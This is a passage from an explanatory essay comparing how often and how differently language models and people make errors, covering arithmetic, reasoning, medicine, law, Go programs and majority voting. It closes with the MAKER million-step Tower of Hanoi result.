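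The repair supports the authors' diagnosis, but some fitted values of q, the number of directions an error can take, are hard to interpret. On the repaired task, q is 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is less than one direction. In another task, q is about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the plausible wrong answers are the same for both. The assumption that inaccuracies push the same way is also uncertain, because a version of the formula that treats them as independent fits the data about equally well. The authors prefer their version because its values of q are easier to interpret. A good fit to a smooth curve is also only indirect evidence about attention, which the experiments did not observe.

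A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. If irrelevant digits cause the errors, labelling each digit with its position should help a model find the relevant ones. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 34 becomes 3x + 4, before multiplying. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original prompt. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

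Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models fail abruptly on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and suggested that the models' reasoning collapses. Raju and Netrapalli included in their prompt a rule that determines every move, so the models did not have to work out a strategy, but accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew. Noise in carrying out a known procedure is therefore enough to produce this kind of failure.

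### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also separated knowing a procedure from carrying it out. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. In the first experiment, the models had to reply with the new total without writing out any reasoning.

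All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. The model's error rate must have averaged at least 4.5% per turn, so it rose as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carried-over errors alone could not explain the drop in accuracy. They considered whether the models did worse because the conversation was getting longer or because it now contained their own mistakes.

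To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented history had no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no more resistant to it than smaller ones. For a model that has learned to predict text, the most likely continuation of a series of wrong sums may well be another wrong sum.

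LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is constant. Self-conditioning breaks both assumptions and makes the outlook worse than the formula implies, because the model becomes less accurate after its first mistake.

When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models write out their reasoning at each turn, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct results, which weakens their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Another is that the models worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

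Two simpler remedies had mixed success. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a model that did not reason at length, because it then saw fewer of its mistakes. This works for a running total, where only the last total matters, but not for tasks that depend on information from much earlier. Telling models to recheck their previous total before continuing worked less well. It helped some models at first, but the extra text used up the space available for the conversation, and the reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

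Earlier errors may also lead to later ones in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failures on three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They judged that errors building on earlier errors accounted for about 20% of the failures on one test, 33% on another and 48% on the third. In one case, an agent searching an online shop kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because judging whether a step was correct is partly a matter of opinion.

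The same paper measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never corrected any, its error rate would have been about 0.01% per number. Each number takes several tokens to process, so the rate per token would have been even lower. LeCun's argument sets no lower limit on e, which by 2025 was very small for the best models on this task.

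### Deductions that take several steps

Adding up a list requires no search, because the prompt specifies each step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, tested a task in which the model has to find the chain of steps itself. They gave models a list of random equalities, such as a1 = a7 and a7 = a4, and asked whether two variables must be equal. The *depth* of a question is the number of equalities in the shortest chain connecting the two variables.

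DeepSeek-V3.2, used without extended reasoning, did well only when the answer was already in the list. With 144 variables, its error rate was about 4% at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. The right answer is always yes if a chain connects two variables, so at depth 3 the model wrongly answered no about 85% of the time. This shows a strong bias toward no. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as near-random, but random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error rate of 50%.

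DeepSeek-R1 almost never failed on the same kind of question, but its error rate rose quickly with depth, from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. If each link in the chain carried the same independent risk, the rate at depth 7 would have been only about 0.09%. One likely reason is that a reasoner must find a chain as well as follow it. Long chains are most common in puzzles with just enough equalities to link many of the variables, where a search has many dead ends. R1 made most of its errors on these puzzles.

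Overall error rates varied greatly between models. On the hardest puzzles with 144 variables, extended reasoning cut DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate from over 90% to about 1%. GPT-5-mini also had an error rate of about 1%, compared with 3.4% for R1 and about 22% for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning did not remove the effect of puzzle size, since R1's error rate rose above 10% on the hardest puzzles with 200 variables.

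Zheng and colleagues also varied the prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning turned off. Stating the rules of equality made no clear difference, and adding worked examples made little difference. The model made fewer errors when the prompt presented the puzzle as a question about whether two points in a network were connected. The logic was identical, so part of the error rate depended on wording, as it does for people attempting Wason's card puzzle.

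### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

Users may assume that a model capable of hard problems is safe on easy ones. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes measuring the *Zero-Error Horizon*, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem correctly. If T_n is the set of all problems of size n or less, and C is the set that the model gets right, then

Zero-Error Horizon = the largest n for which every problem in T_n is also in C

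For multiplication, Sato defines a problem's size as the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 126 means that the model correctly solved all 15,876 problems with numbers from 1 to 126 but failed at least one involving 127. Because the test is exhaustive, it establishes an error rate of zero for numbers up to 126.

In January 2026, Sato reported the following results for GPT-5.2, which was then a recent OpenAI model.

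| Task | Zero-Error Horizon | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s | 4 digits | answered "odd" for 11000 |
| Deciding whether brackets balance | 10 brackets | accepted a string of 11 |
| Finding the fewest colours that a network needs if linked points must differ | 4 points | answered 3 instead of 2 |

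The bracket error is especially surprising because an odd number of brackets can never balance. But the horizon for counting 1s is based on far fewer tests than the horizon for multiplication. There are only 30 binary strings of up to four digits, so a model could get them all right and still have a fairly high error rate.

The test conditions were also strict. Sato used one fixed prompt for each task and told the model to give only the answer, so it could not write out its working or use a calculator. The model always chose its most probable token, which removes random variation between attempts. Sato notes that with tools, the horizon for multiplication might be infinite. Extended reasoning did not always help, however. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 also often got the bracket problem wrong when Sato tried it through the website. These results come from one model at one time, and a newer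 model could have quite different horizons.

A model can make errors within its measured Zero-Error Horizon when the prompt is worded differently. Sato gave the same multiplications to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with five differently worded prompts, and the horizon of one of the larger models ranged from 26 to 43. The measure is also unstable by design, because a single error on a small problem can lower a horizon from 100 to 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm, and suggests that users in dangerous settings try several prompts and rely on the lowest result.

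The Qwen2.5 results also suggest that small and large models make errors for different reasons. The smallest model answered 2 when asked for 1 × 1. Small models were also more likely to be right about products that appear often in a large collection of web text, as one would expect if they had memorised part of the multiplication table. This link almost disappeared in the largest models. Of the largest model's wrong answers, 90% were off by a multiple of 10 between 10 and 100, compared with 58% for the smallest. People make errors like this when they forget to carry. GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 was off by exactly 100, which fits this pattern.

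Two models with the same average accuracy can have different horizons. The two largest Qwen2.5 models were both right on 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99, but under the main prompt one had a horizon of 33 and the other 42. The second model is better for a user who needs every small product to be right.

### What higher reliability costs in length

For most real tasks, testers can't check every possible case, so researchers usually measure how long a task a model can complete at a chosen level of reliability. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates *time horizons* for software tasks, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, is more useful to people who need the model to succeed four times out of five.

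How much shorter depends on how errors add up. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, and no error can be undone, Sinha and colleagues show that the length H at which a model's success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. They draw an optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics that LeCun used, since a gain that looks small on a test of single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. The formula also gives the price of reliability. Going from 50% to 80% success divides the length by about three, and going to 99% divides it by about 69. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours, and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

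If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks a model can handle even more. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work on half of the tasks, and a 2% chance on the rest. It would succeed on 50% of tasks that take 3.8 hours, but would reach 80% only on tasks of about 42 minutes, less than a fifth as long.

If errors build up towards a threshold, as Raju and Netrapalli propose, raising the success rate requires shortening the task much less than it would under a constant error rate. The table compares their formula, again with q = 2 and r = 0.0001, with a constant error rate that gives the same 50% horizon. Each figure is the largest number of steps at which the model still reaches the stated success rate.

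| Success rate required | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 steps | 120 steps |
| 80% | 38 steps | 78 steps |
| 90% | 18 steps | 65 steps |
| 99% | 1 step | 46 steps |

A user therefore cannot infer from a 50% horizon alone how long a task the model can complete with 99% reliability. Someone who needs that reliability has to test the model on tasks of the intended length and, by the rule of three, see about 300 trials without a failure.

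## People and machines tested on the same problems

The error rates given so far for people and language models come from different tasks. For example, the people who built spreadsheets never attempted the long list of additions that researchers gave GPT-5. To find out who makes fewer errors, researchers have to give both the same problems, and the answer then depends a good deal on how they run the test.

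### What a fair comparison needs

People and models need the same questions, the same time and the same aids. If the model has no calculator, the people should not have one either. Researchers also have to say which people they tested, because failure rates on the bat-and-ball problem differed widely between universities. The same model could score higher than one group of students and lower than another.

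The answer key should be independent of the people and machines being compared. If the key is whatever most experts say, a model that is right where the experts are wrong will be marked wrong. The problems should also be new to the model. The bat-and-ball problem appears with its solution on many web pages, and a model trained on them may give the correct answer, five cents, without working it out.

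Test conditions can affect how doctors and machines compare. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or model started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming a disease. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model was right in about 80% of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged about 20%. But the doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists, and they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

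*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial closer to ordinary practice. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases using their normal reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The cases were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Graders marked both the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it without knowing who had written each answer. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4 and 76% for doctors with it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, though with so few cases the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

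The machine did better in both studies, by 60 points in one and 16 in the other. The studies also used different cases and scoring, so access to reference sources is only one possible reason for the difference between the two leads.

Neither result shows whether doctors and models fail on the same cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,133 written cases, about 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and the answers of five language models. The models did better than most individual doctors, but when they missed a diagnosis, doctors often found it. None of the three studies involved examining a patient.

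### Logic with believable and unbelievable conclusions

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" sounds right to many people. Replacing "roses" with "cats" makes the flaw obvious, although the argument has the same form. In a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

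In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether language models make the same mistake. Because the classic problems might have been in the training data, they wrote new ones and gave them to five models and to nearly 1,000 people recruited online in the UK. Each person had up to five minutes per question. The three tasks were completing a simple comparison (if puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles?), judging whether an argument was valid, and solving Wason's card puzzle.

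People and models were both usually right on the comparisons, and believability made no clear difference to their accuracy. Both were only moderately accurate on the arguments, and both tended to accept an argument as valid if its conclusion was believable. The arguments that people got wrong more often were generally also the ones that models got wrong more often. This held even among arguments of the same type, so unbelievable content being harder for everyone does not fully explain the overlap.

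The card puzzle gave a different result. Participants had to choose two of the four cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People did no better than that overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only when the rule described a realistic situation such as showing a passport to travel abroad. The models were generally more accurate than people, and realistic rules helped them even more. People's usual mistake was to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule. The models did this less often, but more often chose a card the rule didn't apply to, such as a consonant when the rule concerns vowels.

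That last difference is less certain than the others. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each possible answer, rather than letting the models write freely. When they calculated this differently, some models' errors looked more like people's. People also had a slightly different format, in which they clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds.

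Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarities. The models may have copied faulty reasoning from the people who wrote their training text, or they may have learned that most statements in ordinary text are believable, which makes believability useful for predicting what comes next. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Removing bad arguments from the training text should reduce errors if the first is right, but if the second is right, models would learn to rely on believability even from text without bad arguments.

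The accuracy figures come from five models of an earlier generation, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' later puzzles show how much written reasoning can reduce errors in deduction. But those puzzles used meaningless symbols, so they don't show whether models are still swayed by believable conclusions.

### Stock orders and moral dilemmas

Researchers have also found models making familiar human errors in a stronger form. One example comes from the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must decide how much stock to buy before knowing how much customers will want. If unsold goods are worthless, the order Q that earns the most on average satisfies

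chance that demand is Q or less = (price − cost) / price

Suppose demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, and each item sells for $12. If items cost $3, the profit margin is 75%, so the best order is 75. If they cost $9, the margin is 25%, and the best order is 25. People tend to order too few when the margin is high and too many when it is low.

CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* describes a study in which Chen Zhi, Liu Jifei and Zhong Yuanguang gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B. The models made 15 decisions in a row, and after each one they were told the demand and their earnings. Their orders were biased in the same direction as people's, often more strongly. When margins were low, GPT-4 over-ordered by 70% more than people did. In the most volatile condition, the models kept changing their orders in response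 to the latest demand, whereas people changed theirs less than 40% of the time.

GPT-4 often worked out the best order correctly and then moved away from it, citing the need to manage risk. It did this even when every possible order was certain to make a profit. GPT-4o, which OpenAI built to be faster, kept more closely to simple formulas and made steadier choices. Giving the models the formula improved their results. The models erred in the same direction as people, but at least GPT-4 did so for a reason that had little to do with arithmetic. The size of the gap between models and people is harder to interpret because the CUHK Business School article does not identify the people behind its human figures. Chen says that newer models still show biases in such tasks, though not always for the same reasons.

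Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, which makes errors harder to define. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group. When the choice was whether to break a moral rule for a better outcome, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Many moral philosophers think harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, so this preference is an error only by some standards.

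A second experiment, with 490 people, tested for a clearer kind of error. Researchers can ask about the same choice in two ways, for example "Should she report him?" and "Should she stay silent?" Anyone who answers no to both has contradicted themselves, whatever the right moral view is. Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no" whichever way the question was asked, a bias that people did not show.

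### Language models against federal judges

In law, machines can be compared directly with experts. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether an earlier ruling, or *precedent*, supported the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure, which was legally irrelevant. Precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant.

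Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had also followed precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

The precedent was deliberately weak, so a judge who ignored it had not necessarily made a mistake. A later experiment had a clearer standard for what counted as a mistake. For *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The judges had to work out which state's law applied, which determined whether damages were capped. Some decided the case as if in Wyoming, where judges follow a fixed *rule* and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others decided it as if in South Dakota, where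 judges follow a looser *standard* and apply the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 followed the law every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges could have scored close to 50% without guessing, because the cap applied in half the versions of the case and a judge who always awarded full damages would have been right in the other half. Klerman and Spamann (2021) did find that many judges awarded full damages where the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published, they report some bias in favour of plaintiffs but none in favour of the more sympathetic side.

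### Error or discretion?

Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, but they warn that judges who depart from it may sometimes be using the discretion that a standard gives them. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case. A ban on vehicles in a park, read literally, would keep out an ambulance, but a good judge would let it in. On this view, a model that always follows the text lacks judges' ability to make such exceptions.

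*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner makes a similar argument. He says law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This is a weaker objection to the models than it sounds. Most people would say no, but perhaps because students lack experience of evidence, procedure and people rather than because they follow precedent too closely.

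Discretion is a plausible defence of the judges who had to apply South Dakota's standard, but a weak one for those who had to apply Wyoming's rule, because under that rule the place of the accident settles the question. Judges also departed from the law under Wyoming's rule. They seemed to do so somewhat less often than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judges given the standard often decided as if the fixed rule applied, which looks more like confusion than a deliberate use of discretion.

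Discretion should also come with reasons that others can examine. In the war crimes case, the judges' written opinions discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, although it seems to have influenced them. Even if sympathy was a good reason to decide differently, readers of the opinions couldn't have known that it played a part. Posner raises the same problem about models, whose stated reasons may not be what produced their decisions. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

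Departures from Wyoming's rule are therefore best counted as errors, and departures from South Dakota's standard as a mix of errors and legitimate choices. Counted this way, GPT-5 still erred less often than the judges on the accident case. But the comparison measures how exactly they applied legal doctrine, which is the only part of judging where answers can be marked right or wrong.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

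When the correct answer is unknown, researchers sometimes use the average of human decisions as a benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) did this to compare models with judges on criminal sentences. Every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges were, and the researchers conclude that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

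The conclusion holds for a model that always proposes the judges' average sentence. Suppose that average is three years too long and individual sentences vary around it with a standard deviation of three years. The judges' average squared error is then bias squared plus noise squared, or 3² + 3² = 18, while the model's is only 3² = 9. But a model that always proposes two years more than the average has a squared error of 5² = 25. It is closer to the average than a typical judge is, but further from the right sentence. Closeness to the average can therefore show that a model is less noisy than judges, but not that it is less biased.

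Different models can also disagree with one another, even when each is consistent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. If different courts relied on different models, people with identical cases could get opposite results, as they can from a harsh judge and a lenient one.

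Models are also less consistent on some legal tasks than on the accident case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) examines claims that models can determine what a term in a contract or statute means, and finds the supporting results "brittle and frequently arbitrary". A model that applies a clear rule perfectly may still give inconsistent answers about what unclear words mean.

Models can also fail when they have to produce a complete judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The judges who read the answers found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure and said that such work would be disqualified, even though the best answers, notably GPT-4.1's, could look professionally drafted to people outside the field. The models failed a human standard, but no human candidates sat the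 exam alongside them, so the study does not show how often people fail it. A person who can write like an experienced judge has usually studied law for years, so polished writing is some evidence of sound reasoning, but a model can write just as well while reasoning badly.

### How a superhuman program can lose to an amateur

All these comparisons average results over questions the researchers chose. An average can hide a weakness that rarely appears by chance but someone can trigger deliberately. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

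Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although human amateurs could beat the new program. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

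Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trick and used it to win 14 out of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. A competent human player would usually notice the threat to the ring, so in these positions the superhuman program made errors that ordinary players would avoid. The same method beat other leading Go programs, which suggests that the fault was not unique to KataGo.

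Such a weakness can go unnoticed when ordinary games rarely expose it. Suppose a program always loses when a certain pattern appears, and the pattern turns up in one ordinary game in 100,000. The pattern adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the program's loss rate, and a test of 1,000 ordinary games would probably not include it. But an opponent who can create the pattern at will can win every game. A program's error rate on ordinary games can therefore be close to zero even when an opponent can force an error rate close to 100%.

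Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. One added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. Another alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them. The third replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some defences worked against the original attack, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general danger.

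Go should be an easy case for such defences, because the rules are exact and a program can play millions of practice games against opponents trying to beat it. Language models accept almost any text, so there are many more possible inputs to defend against. The Go results show that performing better on average than any human is no evidence that a system lacks serious weaknesses, though they don't prove that language models have equally serious ones.

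People also have weaknesses, which magicians and swindlers exploit. But people differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, and someone who keeps losing in the same way will usually change tactics. Every copy of a program with fixed settings has the same weakness until the developers change the program.

### Rate, kind and predictability

The studies give different answers to who errs less and to whether the errors are alike.

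| Task | Who erred less | How the errors compared |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from written cases | Models | Often on different cases |
| Judging arguments | About equal | Largely on the same arguments |
| Wason's card puzzle | Models, in general | Partly different wrong choices |
| Ordering stock | People, compared with GPT-4 | Same direction, larger in the model |
| Moral dilemmas | No agreed key | Stronger omission bias, plus a "no" bias that people lack |
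| Choice of law | GPT-5 | Judges departed from the law; GPT-5 made no errors |

The models' advantage is clearest on problems that supply all the relevant facts and can be solved by a definite method. Models can still fail on such problems, as GPT-4 did when it found the best stock order and then rejected it. The table mixes models from several years, so its middle column will become outdated sooner than its last.

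Knowing how people go wrong helps predict some machine errors. Believable conclusions mislead both people and machines, and both order too much stock when margins are low. But knowing about human errors doesn't help predict the "no" bias or the ring of stones error, because people don't share those faults. A tester who looks only for human mistakes will miss them, and a user who judges a model as they would a colleague may trust it most when it is about to fail.

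## Reducing errors by repeating and voting

When one answer is not reliable enough, the question can be asked several times and the most common answer taken. Suppose a clerk or a program has a 10% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong on each attempt, independent of the other attempts. The majority of three attempts is wrong only when at least two are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The table gives the majority's error rate for other cases.

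| Error rate of one attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 11 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely. If each attempt is wrong 60% of the time, voting makes the result worse.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The table assumes that nobody miscounts the votes. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956). He considered machines in which every part, including those that take the majority, gives the wrong output with some probability ε. In a long chain of such parts, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

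His remedy was to build each circuit in triplicate and feed the three outputs into a part that passes on the majority. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η, then

new error rate = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong, and the rest of the formula allows for a failure of the majority part itself. The designer repeats the voting at every stage of the machine. If ε is below 1/6, or about 17%, the error rate settles somewhat above ε, however many stages there are. With ε = 1%, it settles at about 1.03%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50% despite the voting.

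One sixth is optimistic because it applies only where the three inputs should agree. The parts that do the machine's work receive inputs that may correctly differ, and von Neumann's full proof required ε to be below 0.73%. His construction also roughly triples the number of parts for each extra link in the longest chain, which he called impractical. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact threshold for a class of circuits whose parts have an odd number of inputs.

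Triplication cannot bring the error rate below ε, because a machine's output is only as reliable as its last part. To get below this limit, von Neumann proposed *multiplexing*, in which a bundle of many wires carries each signal and the signal counts as "on" if nearly all the wires are on. With enough wires, the chance of a wrong reading can be made as small as one likes. This works only if the faulty wires are scattered at random, so his design shuffles the wires between stages.

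With language models, an ordinary program counts the votes and practically never miscounts, so ε is close to zero. The accuracy of the result then depends on how often each answer is wrong and whether the errors are independent.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and every one had to be right. A model that got 99.9% of the moves right would make about 1,000 errors.

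Their system, MAKER, splits the task into single moves and makes separate calls to the model for each one. Each call contains the rules, the procedure to follow, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next call. Because no call includes a long record of the model's own moves, the model avoids the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

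For each move, MAKER collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format and collects another, since early experiments suggested that both problems are signs of faulty reasoning.

The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula if one assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival. Let p be the chance that a vote is right. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes, it has n + k votes, and any particular sequence of this kind has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the rival wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever n is, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. In other words,

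chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing a task of s steps without error is this number raised to the power s. The table gives the results for 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At p = 0.99, raising k by one makes an error at any given step about 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead of only one more vote for the same overall reliability. This is why k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If f is the acceptable chance of failure on the whole task, and f is small, then k is approximately

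k ≈ ln(s/f) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The expected number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), so at p = 0.99 a lead of four costs just over four answers per step.

Splitting the task before voting is essential, because long answers rarely match. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at p = 0.99, Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

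The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it was projected to be cheaper than the other commercial models considered. The model made errors in about one in 1,000 answers of normal length. With k set to 3, a value chosen to give at least a 95% chance of success, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Most moves needed only three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round. Step 10,241 was an outlier that took 18 rounds. The model sometimes mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one, and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The wrong answers shown in the paper contain the same move but record the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates, which helped the right answer win.

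Other steps also showed signs of correlated errors. If every step had carried the same risk, the first two votes should have both been wrong at no more than one or two of the million steps. When the researchers included overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones, these double errors were much more common. Discarding those answers removed some of the double errors but changed the average error rate much less.

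### How far the result extends

One flawless run is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. By the rule of three, a million correct steps rule out only error rates above about three in a million after voting, and at that rate about one run in twenty would be flawless. The measured error rate of single votes, combined with the formula, is stronger evidence for the projected 95%.

The puzzle also suited the method unusually well because the prompt supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. A program of a few lines can apply this rule without error. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test how reliably models carry out instructions, and the puzzle is a fair test of that, but it provides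 little evidence about work in which nobody has yet found the steps.

The system could also count votes by exact matching, because each move has one right answer in one format. Exact matching works less well for programs, because correct programs for the same task can differ in almost every line. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives this as the reason that voting among five samples raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming tasks.

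A check specific to the puzzle also helped the voting somewhat. The program that read the answers rejected any position in which disks 1 to 20 did not each appear exactly once. Few tasks offer such an easy way to spot a bad answer.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini break multiplication problems into steps itself and vote on both the steps and their results. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This suggests that people don't always have to supply the steps, though multiplication has well-known methods and exact answers.

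### When the most common answer is wrong

The formula for MAKER assumes that the right answer is the model's most likely answer at every step. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time at one step in 100,000, the 20-disk puzzle would contain about ten such steps. The right answer would win the vote at each one only 23% of the time with k = 3, and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. About ten steps would therefore go wrong however many votes the system took.

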